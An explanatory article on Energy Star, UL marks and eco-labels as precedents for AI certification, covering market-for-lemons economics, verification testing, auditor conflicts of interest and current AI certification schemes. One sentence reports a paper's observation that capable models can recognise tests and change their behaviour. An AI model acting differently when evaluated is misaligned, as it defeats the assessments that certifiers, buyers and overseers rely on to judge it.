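# Energy Star and third-party certification labels as models for AI certification

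## How Energy Star, UL marks and eco-labels work

Energy Star is a voluntary label that the United States government lets manufacturers put on energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992, and it has since spread from computers to refrigerators, houses and office towers. Similar schemes cover other qualities. The letters UL in a circle appear on electrical goods that have passed safety tests. Green-building ratings grade offices and schools, and eco-labels appear on products from paint to printer paper. People who want some check on artificial intelligence without new regulation often cite these schemes, especially Energy Star, as a model for certifying AI systems.

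Energy Star, UL marks and eco-labels all help buyers judge qualities they cannot see. A shopper can see a refrigerator's colour and size but not how much electricity it will use over the next fifteen years, and nobody can tell by looking at a wire whether it will start a fire. The manufacturer knows, or can find out. Economists call this gap between what sellers and buyers know an information asymmetry. It harms honest manufacturers as well as buyers, since a firm that pays for a better compressor cannot easily charge for an improvement that customers cannot see.

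### The basic terms

To earn the Energy Star label, a new refrigerator must satisfy a *specification*, the criteria and test method written by EPA. The manufacturer applies, and a laboratory measures the refrigerator's energy use. A *certification body*, which is a separate organisation, reviews the results and grants *certification*, a formal statement that the product meets the criteria. (Processes, people and organisations can also be certified.) The *label*, or mark, shows buyers that the product is certified. Shoppers use it, as do government purchasing officers and utilities deciding which models deserve a rebate. A laboratory may later do *verification testing*, which means testing the same model again to see whether the units on sale still comply.

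*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) distinguishes certification by the maker (first-party), by the buyer or user (second-party) and by an entity that is neither (third-party). In first-party certification, or *self-certification*, the firm states that its product complies and uses the label with no outside check beforehand.

A label can fail even if everyone follows the procedure. If a certified refrigerator uses more electricity than the specification allows, the label is false, which scholars of certification call *symbol-substance decoupling*. If the refrigerator meets the specification but the household's electricity use does not fall because the buyer chose a much larger model than before, the label is accurate but does not achieve its purpose, which is called *means-ends decoupling*. Labels, like standards and codes, are also part of what lawyers call *soft law*, because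 they set expectations that government cannot directly enforce.

### How a product earns the Energy Star

EPA created Energy Star under the Clean Air Act to cut pollution from power stations without regulating anyone. The first labels went on computers and monitors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), EPA added buildings and new homes in 1995, and the Department of Energy (DOE) gained a formal role in 1996. Congress wrote the programme into law in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The programme expanded to factories in 2006, and the label now covers more than 70 product categories. EPA has also retired categories, ending the specifications for most lamps and light fittings at the close of 2024 because ordinary lighting had become so efficient.

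According to ENERGY STAR's website, a manufacturer first signs a partnership agreement with EPA that governs use of the trademark. It then has the model tested at one of more than 500 laboratories that EPA recognises, and one of more than twenty certification bodies reviews the results against the specification. The manufacturer may market the model with the label only after it passes and appears on EPA's public list of certified products. This outside review began in 2011, the year after congressional auditors showed in a covert test how easily bogus products could qualify.

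Each year, the certification bodies have a percentage of the certified Energy Star models in each category retested. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least half of the models tested must be chosen at random. The rest may be models with earlier failures or high sales, or models that a consumer group or competitor has asked the programme to check. Manufacturers pay for this testing. DOE runs a smaller, publicly funded testing programme that targets products with a poor record, new technology or known performance problems instead of sampling at random. EPA also audits shops for misuse of the mark.

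Buildings earn the Energy Star label for their energy performance in use, whereas a refrigerator qualifies through a laboratory test of the model. An office block gets a score from 1 to 100 that compares its energy use with that of similar buildings nationwide. It needs at least 75, meaning it does better than three quarters of them. A licensed engineer or architect verifies the figures before the owner applies.

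### Why the criteria have to move

The label is meant to identify the better products in a category, which it no longer does once most products carry it. EPA therefore considers revising a specification when certified products reach about 50% of the market. A 2009 agreement between the two agencies called for earlier reviews of specifications for longer-lived products such as home appliances, either every three years or when certified products reach about 35% of the market. This is probably because a refrigerator bought under a loose specification stays in use for a decade or more, whereas an office replaces its computers within a few years.

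Neither figure triggers a revision automatically. ENERGY STAR lists other grounds for revision, including a change in the federal minimum standards, new technology, problems with a test procedure, and evidence that consumers are not getting the savings they expected. Under a tighter specification, buyers must still be able to recover any extra purchase price through lower bills within a reasonable time. The product must also keep the features people want, and the efficiency must come from non-proprietary technology that more than one manufacturer offers. EPA will not write a specification for anything it cannot measure and verify by testing.

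Manufacturers may, however, respond to changing criteria by withholding information from EPA. The American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star*, a 2025 think-tank analysis, argues that they know more than the agency about what is technically possible and may fear that disclosing it will bring a stricter specification. The information asymmetry that the label is supposed to correct for buyers would then reappear between manufacturers and EPA. The argument is plausible, but the analysis gives no example of this happening.

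### What gives a voluntary label force

No law requires manufacturers to take part in Energy Star. But the 2005 Act requires federal agencies to buy Energy Star products when they purchase energy-using equipment, and the government must also, with some exceptions, choose certified buildings for new leases. This gives firms that want federal business a strong reason to seek the label. The American Action Forum, which otherwise defends the programme, objects that such rules make it less voluntary and shut some firms out of government contracts.

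Utilities commonly tie their rebates to the ENERGY STAR label, and as of 2025 several federal tax credits and rebates did too. Through the Retail Products Platform, sponsors of efficiency programmes work together to encourage retailers to stock and promote qualifying models, according to ENERGY STAR. States and cities have also built their own rules for large buildings around the programme's free software for tracking energy use. Much of the label's influence therefore comes from institutions that have written it into their own rules, and shoppers may notice that influence only as a lower price.

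### A change of owner

EPA staff learned at an internal meeting in early May 2025 that the agency planned to close the programme, the Associated Press reported (Phillis and St. John, 2025, *EPA plans to eliminate Energy Star*). President Trump had tried to end it during his first term, but the attempt failed after appliance manufacturers and lawmakers of both parties resisted, according to CBS News' *Trump administration plans to eliminate the Energy Star program after 3 decades*. They resisted again, and the trade publication Facilities Dive counted more than 1,200 groups that signed letters to Congress, including associations of appliance makers and of heating and cooling installers.

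Congress responded in January 2026 by requiring EPA to spend at least $33,024,000 on Energy Star in fiscal 2026, the first time it had set a mandatory level for the programme. Between 2007 and 2011, EPA and the Department of Energy together received an average of $58 million a year for it, unadjusted for inflation.

EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), in effect since 3 March, makes DOE the programme's lead agency. It runs for ten years but is expressly non-binding, and either agency can leave on a year's notice. Congress did not have to approve it, because the 2005 statute lets the two agencies divide the work by agreement. On 28 August they released a transition plan, and the transfer will be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's *Voluntary Consensus Standards* page. ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE*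 (2026) reports that the trademark and the partnership agreements, including those with Canada, Japan and Switzerland, move to DOE.

Energy Star has survived, but the episode shows how much a label depends on the agency that owns it, which holds the trademark, signs the contracts, recognises the laboratories and writes the specifications. If the agency loses interest, the label can deteriorate without anyone abolishing it. Reott (2026), in *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads*, points out that the statute directs the agencies to update the product criteria regularly. Yet the August plan acknowledges that EPA has not worked on updating specifications since early 2025. A few new ones took effect after that, such as those for dehumidifiers and air cleaners in October 2025, presumably because EPA had settled them before the pause. But the specification for clothes washers dates from February 2018,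 and its successor is still in development, as ENERGY STAR's *Product Specifications & Partner Commitments Search* shows. The label on certified washers is still accurate, because they meet the 2018 criteria, but it becomes less useful to buyers as ordinary washers catch up. Staff cuts have had a more visible effect. Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026) reports that they slowed the certification of new products.

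It is less clear whether trust will transfer to DOE along with the trademark. EPA used to say that manufacturers shared the data behind the specifications only because they trusted it as an impartial arbiter. Trade associations have welcomed DOE, which already has the laboratories and technical staff, but their approval may partly reflect relief, since they had just spent a year fearing that there would be no programme at all.

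### UL: a mark that insurers wanted

The UL mark began with private insurers that stood to lose money from fires. In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair in buildings of jute and plaster, with more electrical wiring than any real city then had, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, they brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring, and eventually insured the fair. Merrill then set up a testing laboratory above a Chicago fire station with $350 worth of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' associations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The laboratory incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901.

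UL's first official test, on 24 March 1894, was of an asbestos paper that the seller described as fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but rejected the other claim. According to UL's authorised history, the work of UL and other fire experts later helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools, where it proved deadly to people who inhaled it. Merrill's result was correct, but he had tested only how the paper responded to fire and moisture. A certification covers only the criteria written for it, and in 1894 there was no criterion for the danger of inhaling asbestos.

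At first UL tested samples and sent its reports to insurers. In 1906 it added a label for individual products and began using inspectors. After the laboratory had passed a sample and a council of outside experts had approved the findings, a local inspector went to the factory with a handbook written for that product, checked the first lot step by step, and came back regularly. UL also retested appliances at least once a year. By the early 1920s its inspectors were visiting thousands of factories. These checks were needed because a unit made two years after the sample was tested might contain cheaper wire. Energy Star checks for the same kind of problem by retesting models already on the market.

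Merrill also had to settle who would pay for UL's work. UL stopped relying on insurers' money in 1916 (Underwriters Laboratories gives the year as 1917) and from then on relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it judged. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and about half failed around that time. As further safeguards, Lytton writes, UL forbade its staff to accept gifts, rotated inspectors among routes in the larger regions, and gave final approval to council members with no commercial interest in the devices. Both accounts are sympathetic, since one comes from UL itself and the other argues for private certification. Still, the safeguards are specific, and Lytton takes most of them from an independent historian, Scott Knowles.

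Manufacturers could not ignore the UL mark because insurers made coverage conditional on UL-approved building materials, and local governments copied UL standards into their building codes, giving those private standards the force of law. Cheit (1990) notes in *Setting Safety Standards* that large retailers also pressed manufacturers to comply with private safety standards. J. C. Penney, for example, wrote such standards into its purchase orders. He concludes that scores of supposedly voluntary standards are coercive. By his count, UL had more than five hundred published safety standards in force, while the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted about a dozen since 1973, several of which the courts had struck down.

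The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires many kinds of electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved by a laboratory it recognises. UL is one of several such laboratories, so the rule makes a safety mark compulsory without giving UL a monopoly.

The UL mark sets a minimum safety standard that ideally every toaster on sale would meet, so a market share near 100% counts as success. Energy Star is meant to distinguish some products from the rest, and its managers start to consider stricter criteria when its market share reaches 50%. The two also differ in who bears the cost of a bad certificate. Insurers that relied on a worthless safety mark would have to pay for the resulting fires, so they had a reason to monitor the laboratory. If a certified refrigerator uses too much power, the cost falls on a household that will probably never notice.

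### Three types of eco-label

Environmental labels vary even more, and some involve no certification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary technical standards, divides these labels into three types.

An independent body awards a Type I label to products that meet criteria covering several environmental effects over their life cycle. Germany's Blue Angel, dating from 1978, is the oldest well-known example. A buyer who sees it on a pack of recycled paper knows the paper has met an independent body's criteria, without needing to know the details.

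A Type II label is the maker's own claim, such as "made from 80% recycled plastic" on a shampoo bottle. ISO has rules for the wording of these claims and the evidence behind them, but it does not require an outside check before the product goes on sale. Most complaints of *greenwashing* (false, vague or unsupported environmental claims) are about claims like these.

Type III is a published set of figures, known as an environmental product declaration. A cement producer, for instance, may report the carbon dioxide emitted and the energy and water used in making a tonne of its cement, calculated by common rules and verified independently. There is no pass mark, so even a highly polluting cement can have a faultless declaration, and the architect or engineer must compare the figures and decide. This suits professional buyers with time and training, but would be of little use to shoppers choosing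 a shampoo.

Energy Star does not fit any of the three types exactly. Its outside certification resembles Type I, but it covers only the energy a product uses, not what went into making it. Before 2011, most of its product labels relied on the manufacturer's own claims, as Type II labels do, and shoppers could not tell this from the blue mark on the box.

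## The case for certifying AI with a label, and the case against relying on it

A company that buys software to screen job applications cannot tell from a demonstration whether the software treats men and women alike. It might find out after thousands of decisions, if it kept the right records. It would have more trouble finding out how thoroughly the developer tested the software before selling it, because the evidence is in the developer's own files. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, call fairness a *credence attribute*, meaning that outsiders can detect it only through repeated observation or at great cost. The extent of testing is a *Potemkin attribute*, which nobody can establish without inside information. A certification body could help with both, since it can collect more observations than any single buyer and ask for records that a developer would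 not show a customer.

### Why careful developers may go unrewarded

The main economic argument for an AI label comes from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where a lemon is a bad used car that looks like a good one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Digital Trust Council, applies the argument to AI. One developer pays for a safety team, an ethics board and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave). Its competitor pays for none of this but uses the same marketing language. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, so they discount both sets of claims equally, and the careful developer cannot charge more for its care.

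Suppose half of all developers are careful, and a buyer would pay $100 for a careful developer's system but only $40 for a careless one's. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70. If the careful system costs $80 to make and the careless one $30, careful developers lose $10 on every sale at that price, while careless ones make $40. Careful developers then become careless or leave the market. Once buyers realise that only careless systems remain, the price falls to $40, and buyers cannot find a careful system even though they would pay $100 for one and it would cost $80 to make.

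A label that only careful developers can get solves the problem, because their systems then sell for $100, but the label has to be fairly accurate. If half of the careless developers also get it, the average labelled system is worth $80 and careful developers only break even. If certification adds $5 to the cost of each careful system, they break even when just a third of the careless developers get the label. Symbol-substance decoupling, in which developers get the label without doing the careful work, therefore harms buyers and also removes the reward that was meant to encourage that work.

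An alternative to certification is for developers to publish what they know about their systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that this would work, because a firm that documents its system's limitations gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of its weaknesses, while a firm that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Buyers also have little reason to believe disclosures that nobody has checked.

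The paper has weaker evidence that the market would reward a credible label. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. This fits the lemons argument, though the sample is small and respondents who believe these practices improve financial results may not pay for them. The argument also assumes that buyers want the hidden quality. An employer may have little reason to pay extra for software that is fair to applicants it will never meet, even if a label makes the difference clear.

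### What the advocates borrow from Energy Star

Cihon and colleagues, who are often cited in this debate, name Energy Star only as one familiar example of certification, alongside the ISO 9001 standard for quality management and the European Union's compulsory CE mark. They draw most of their argument, including the two kinds of decoupling, from management research on why firms adopt certification sincerely or only for show.

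Based on that research, they say assessors should be independent, gather their own evidence and reassess firms regularly, and firms that fail should lose reputation or customers. They also say the assessment should be light enough that good firms still apply. That will be difficult if assessors must collect all the evidence themselves.

The paper also explains how AI certification could be accurate and still miss its purpose. A rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well might keep them using it after better datasets appear. A performance standard might lead developers to use more computing power and therefore more energy. Because the technology changes quickly, the paper recommends criteria likely to stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, together with technical criteria that certifiers revise as methods improve.

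In *Market Development* (2024), part of its report on AI accountability, the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) makes the comparison much more directly, citing Energy Star as a label that buyers recognise and trust. It also cites LEED, the non-profit US Green Building Council's rating system for green buildings, which grades projects as certified, silver, gold or platinum. Some who advised the agency saw LEED as a sign that a voluntary label could prepare the way for law. The Policing Project at New York University argued that LEED had given lawmakers an objective standard on which to base building regulations.

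NTIA also suggests that if legislators created *liability safe harbours*, which protect firms from some lawsuits, certification could be a way to qualify for them. The Energy Star model has no such provision. A safe harbour would give developers a strong reason to apply for certification. It would also make certification errors more serious, since a person harmed by a wrongly certified system might lose the right to compensation.

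NTIA's evidence for Energy Star's success is weak, however, because its figures for household savings and avoided emissions come from the programme's own website. The agency acknowledges that new certification schemes struggle to gain legitimacy, and it leaves open whether government or private bodies should run one for AI.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want to certify *outcomes*, the effects a system has on people once it is in use. They distinguish these from *outputs*, such as benchmark scores or the share of harmful requests a model refuses. They look to certification in healthcare, sustainability and security for ways to turn complicated evidence into a signal buyers can use. In high-stakes settings, they would ask for proof of benefit as well as proof that the system does no harm.

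Energy Star's building label, which reflects a building's performance in use, is a closer precedent for certifying how AI performs in use than its product label. An AI label of this kind would also have to cover how the customer uses the system. The same hiring software might produce good results for an employer whose staff review its recommendations and bad results for one whose staff accept them all.

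Advocates of AI labels disagree about what to certify. An assessor can easily confirm that developers attended an ethics course, but the course may have no effect on the product. People want to know whether a hiring tool leads to better and fairer hiring, and finding out could take years.

### What voluntary schemes have achieved without law

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese examined three environmental schemes for a 2020 workshop on governing AI through soft law. Coglianese reports in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy* that all three had modest participation and apparently small environmental effects.

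The best-studied of them is ISO 14001, a standard for how a company manages its environmental impact. The company sets its own goals, writes procedures for meeting them, checks its progress and makes corrections. It does not have to meet any particular level of environmental performance beyond what the law requires. An outside auditor visits every year and reassesses the whole system every three years, at a reported cost of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. The results stay private, and a company that fails can correct the faults and keep its certificate.

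Measuring the effect of ISO 14001 is difficult because companies that volunteer for it may already have been more committed to the environment. Coglianese thinks the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski have probably dealt with this problem best. They found that certified facilities spent an average of one week less out of compliance with environmental regulations than similar uncertified ones. Coglianese calculates from their results that certified facilities ranked at most about three percentiles better on toxic emissions. Even these gains might partly reflect better paperwork, because companies report their own emissions.

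Cihon and colleagues also use studies of ISO 14001, but as evidence that well-designed certification works. They report significant correlations between certificates and good management practices, and between those practices and environmental performance. The two accounts are compatible, since an effect can be statistically significant and still small. The size of the effect matters more for AI policy, because a certificate that reduced serious failures by a few per cent might be worth having but would be a poor reason to do without regulation.

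Low participation also limits the effect. In 2019 about 7,500 facilities in the United States had ISO 14001 certificates, roughly 2% of those whose environmental impact requires a federal air or water permit. LEED had certified 37,840 US projects by 2020, equal to about 0.6% of the country's commercial buildings, although its share of new construction was considerably higher. Almost all of those LEED certificates were based on design documents rather than the finished building's measured energy use. One review of the research found ten studies in which LEED buildings appeared more efficient in use and eight in which they did not.

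Forest certification is a little more encouraging. The World Wildlife Fund launched the Forest Stewardship Council, and an American timber trade association created a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. Coglianese notes that competition for credibility may have pushed the industry's scheme to improve. But he warns that competing labels can also drive standards down, or become so numerous that none means much to buyers.

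He still sees a place for voluntary schemes. They can start when a legislature is deadlocked, adapt faster than statutes and reward firms that go beyond the legal minimum. They can also strengthen the law, for instance when a government buys only from certified firms. But he worries that their success often depends on existing law. One voluntary water-pollution programme worked mainly because polluters feared enforcement. Energy Star partly supports his argument, since much of its influence comes from federal purchasing rules and utility rebates.

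*Governing Emerging Technologies Through Soft Law* (2020), by Gary Marchant and colleagues, which NTIA quotes, argues that soft law is weakest in effectiveness and credibility. Soft-law provisions are often so broad that nobody can determine objectively whether a firm has complied, especially if the firm does not have to report anything. A certification scheme can add reporting and monitoring, but it still needs a precise criterion. An auditor can check whether a firm has tested a hiring tool for different error rates between men and women, but can do little with a requirement to "respect fairness".

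### The danger of unearned credibility

Some critics fear that a label would make matters worse by giving buyers confidence in a product that nobody knows how to assess. Some AI companies already engage in *ethics washing*, announcing ethical principles to improve their reputations and then failing to act on them. A certificate adds an outside body's reputation to the company's own. In the lemons market, suspicious buyers protect themselves by paying less. A misleading label may lead them to pay $100 for a system worth $40, or to use it for decisions they would never have entrusted to an unlabelled product.

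Coglianese raises this objection about environmental schemes. He argues that schemes requiring documents and procedures but not results can amount to greenwashing, and that voluntary programmes may reduce political support for stronger laws. When ISO began work on its environmental management standard in 1992, businesses did hope that showing they could manage their own affairs would reduce the pressure for more regulation.

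Cihon and colleagues see certification as a remedy for ethics washing, because a company would have to prove its claims to an assessor. This is convincing if the assessor has a reliable test, but the same paper describes the methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security as still under development in 2021. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add the newer difficulty that the most capable models can increasingly recognise a test and change their behaviour.

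The objection is more persuasive against labels that promise something as broad as "trustworthy AI" than against narrow claims that an outsider can check. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, which forbids employers to use automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers and applicants can know what kind of problem the auditor was looking for, although a recent audit does not prove that a tool is fair.

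### AI certificates in late 2026

A 2021 survey by Cihon and colleagues found AI certification schemes for systems, individuals and organisations but none for management processes. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI counterpart of ISO 14001, filled that gap when it was published in December 2023. Independent certification bodies audit how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained a certificate in January 2025. Such a certificate covers the company's management system, not the behaviour of any particular model, so Coglianese's criticism of ISO 14001 applies here too.

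CertifAIEd, a programme run by the engineers' association IEEE, comes closer to a product label. Assessors check a particular AI system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The programme also certifies people trained to carry out these assessments.

UL Solutions, the company that now runs UL's testing business, offers its familiar mark for AI. UL Solutions (2025) published the criteria, UL 3115, on 31 October 2025. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", a set of requirements that the company writes itself for technology without an established UL standard. Assessments cover robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias.

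The first two certificates followed in March 2026, according to UL Solutions (2026). One went to software from Qcells that forecasts and coordinates energy supply and demand for data centres. The other went to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which monitors and controls equipment in buildings. Both products do specific jobs in settings that engineers understand well, so an assessor can say fairly clearly what would count as a failure. A general-purpose chatbot would be much harder to assess.

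UL's reputation helps buyers take the new certificate seriously. But the company earned that reputation largely by testing for fire and electric shock, and critics might worry that buyers will assume it can judge fairness equally well. UL Solutions also sells advice on responsible AI development, whereas the rules for ISO 14001 bar auditors from consulting for organisations that seek certification.

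No AI scheme is nearly as well known to the public as Energy Star, and the number of alternatives may make it harder for any one of them to become so. Faveri and colleagues refer to a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and report that firms are unsure which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary cybersecurity label for internet-connected household products such as security cameras and baby monitors. ExecutiveGov reports that its designers modelled it partly on Energy Star. An accredited laboratory will test each product, and a private "label administrator" will decide whether it may carry the mark. A code on the label will link to information such as how long the manufacturer promises to provide security updates.

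The Biden administration announced the programme in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted its rules in March 2024. In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions as lead administrator, responsible for developing the standards and test procedures. The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over the company's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL Solutions withdrew on 19 December 2025, and in April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, which it had also conditionally approved as a label administrator.

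No product carries the mark yet. Olivia Trusty, the commissioner now in charge, aims to have labels on products in 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). The FCC still has to settle the security requirements, the tests and the public register of certified products. It has also declined to create a safe harbour of the kind NTIA suggested for AI. A manufacturer that uses the mark will be making a public claim about its product's security, and could be sued if hackers break in.

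A refrigerator stays roughly as efficient as it was when the laboratory tested it, but a camera can become insecure the day someone discovers a flaw in its software. The FCC's security bureau therefore wants manufacturers to renew their certification every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). A stakeholder committee had recommended five years, arguing that more frequent renewals would burden manufacturers. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, cameras and products for children, and is taking comments until 23 December 2026.

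Even three years would be a long time for AI, because developers may replace a model several times in that period and some products change through wireless updates after the customer has bought them. The device security programme has government backing and a proven example to follow, but more than three years after its launch it has not finished writing its criteria. A dispute about China caused many of the delays, so they do not show that a digital label is impossible. But trustworthy AI is probably harder to define than device security.

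### Two questions of fact

Much of the disagreement depends on whether certification bodies can keep a label accurate as products change. If they can, careful developers have a way to earn more for their work, and the ethics-washing objection is much weaker. Otherwise, the label may benefit the developers who are best at passing assessments.

A truthful label still has to lead buyers to choose differently, or developers to build safer systems than they would have built anyway. Coglianese's doubts would weaken if labels did this without purchasing rules or the threat of regulation. If labels need that support, advocates of an AI label will also have to persuade governments, insurers or large customers to require the label.

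## Does the label mean that the product meets the standard?

Before 2011, manufacturers certified most Energy Star products themselves. The Government Accountability Office (2010), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily someone could abuse this arrangement. According to its report, *Energy Star Program*, investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the programme phoned or visited, and the investigators could download the label before any of their products had qualified.

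The investigation ran from June 2009 to March 2010. The invented firms applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist, with energy figures that met the criteria on paper. The programme certified 15 and rejected two. It had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

One of the 15 applications described a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The investigators submitted it through an automated system that flagged only unusual data, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor received approval within 30 minutes. Officials did question the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best certified model, but they accepted an e-mail confirming the figure.

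Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after finding that the Home Ventilating Institute had not tested it, and a fluorescent bulb because it had no certification from an accredited laboratory. The third product, a room air cleaner, needed a file number from Underwriters Laboratories. The investigators left that space blank and, when asked, replied by e-mail that the product met the laboratory's ozone standard. Officials approved the air cleaner without checking with the laboratory, although the picture on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights, was among the three products left undecided. Outside verification therefore kept products from wrongly getting the label only when officials contacted the outside body.

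GAO did not examine the checks on products already on sale. Officials told its investigators that manufacturers tested one another's products and that the programme retested some popular models. Competitors sometimes exposed false claims, but inspectors general at both agencies had found no robust process for testing products on the market. GAO's experiment shows how easily a dishonest firm could get the label, but not how many real products carried it wrongly.

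### Testing products that are already on sale

EPA published a plan for outside testing in December 2009, while GAO's investigation was still under way. The outside review introduced in 2011 would stop a product like GAO's alarm clock, because a laboratory would need an actual clock to test. AHAM, the appliance makers' association, says that every labelled product has also had to belong to a verification programme since 1 January 2011. AHAM runs one of these programmes.

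ENERGY STAR's current rules, updated in January 2026, require certification bodies to test at least 10% of the models in most categories, including refrigerators and clothes washers. The minimum is 5% for some others, such as computers and windows.

The brand owner does not normally supply the unit for testing. If a certification body takes one straight from the factory, EPA asks it to explain why on the reporting form. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare an unusually good refrigerator for the laboratory. According to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*, brand owners can dispute a failed test before EPA disqualifies the model. If EPA disqualifies it, the agency publishes the model's name and requires the brand owner to take corrective steps.

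In 2023 laboratories completed tests on 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, which the agency reports as a compliance rate of 94%. The category figures in EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* show that lighting accounted for most of the disqualifications:

| Products | Models tested | Models disqualified | Disqualified as a share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, luminaires and decorative light strings | 132 | 45 | 34% |
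| Everything else | 1,086 | 29 | 2.7% |
| All products | 1,218 | 74 | 6.1% |

These percentages probably overstate the failure rate for all products on sale, because up to half of the sample may be models that EPA nominated, often because it suspected a problem, rather than models picked at random. EPA's form records how each model was selected, so the agency could report the random sample separately, but the 2023 summary combines the two groups.

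The two columns also cover different periods, because some models disqualified in 2023 had failed their tests in earlier years. A test of how long a bulb lasts can begin in one year and finish in the next. Laboratories tested 21 lamps in 2023 and EPA disqualified 18, but these figures don't mean that 86% of certified lamps fell short of the standard.

Even so, the label seems to have been accurate for the great majority of models outside lighting. The 2.7% figure is far below the quarter of labelled systems at which certification stopped paying for careful developers in the lemons example, although that threshold depends on invented prices. The label may have been much less reliable for lighting.

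EPA responded to the lighting problem by increasing oversight of the factories that made the bulbs. From 2013, if a compact fluorescent bulb failed testing, its brand owner had to monitor the factory more closely, and other bulbs from the same factory went for extra testing. ENERGY STAR says the disqualification rate for these bulbs then fell "meaningfully". The agency later applied similar oversight to LED bulbs.

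Overall compliance changed little between 2012 and 2023. A heating and cooling trade association reported a rate of 97.2% for its members' products in 2012, four percentage points above the programme's average, according to ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013). The average was therefore about 93%, close to the 2023 figure. In May 2026, ENERGY STAR's website still listed the 2023 results as the latest, so there are no published annual figures for the period of staff cuts and the move to DOE. When those figures appear, the overall rate may look better simply because EPA retired most lighting specifications at the end of 2024.

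### When the company pays its auditor

Energy Star's certification bodies are separate from the manufacturers, but the manufacturers pay them. An auditor in this position may lose business by reporting bad news. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, to measure the effect of this conflict of interest.

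The state required these plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and measured air and water pollution. It already had rules to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams had to renew their licences every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

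The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random;
- auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

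To see how the old system performed, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that were still paying their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine airborne particles and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

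Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the central fund paid them. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment is strong evidence that formal independence is not enough, since the auditors under the old system were also third parties. It is less helpful in choosing a remedy, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and cannot say how much random assignment, higher pay or surprise visits would achieve alone. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, as the authorities had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the study. Under a voluntary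 label, a company that dislikes an honest report can give up the label.

A voluntary label can end up on less trustworthy products, as happened with the privacy company TRUSTe, which let websites display a seal if they met its privacy requirements. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a firm that gave websites new e-mail addresses to see how much junk mail followed and installed their programs to look for spyware. Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type.

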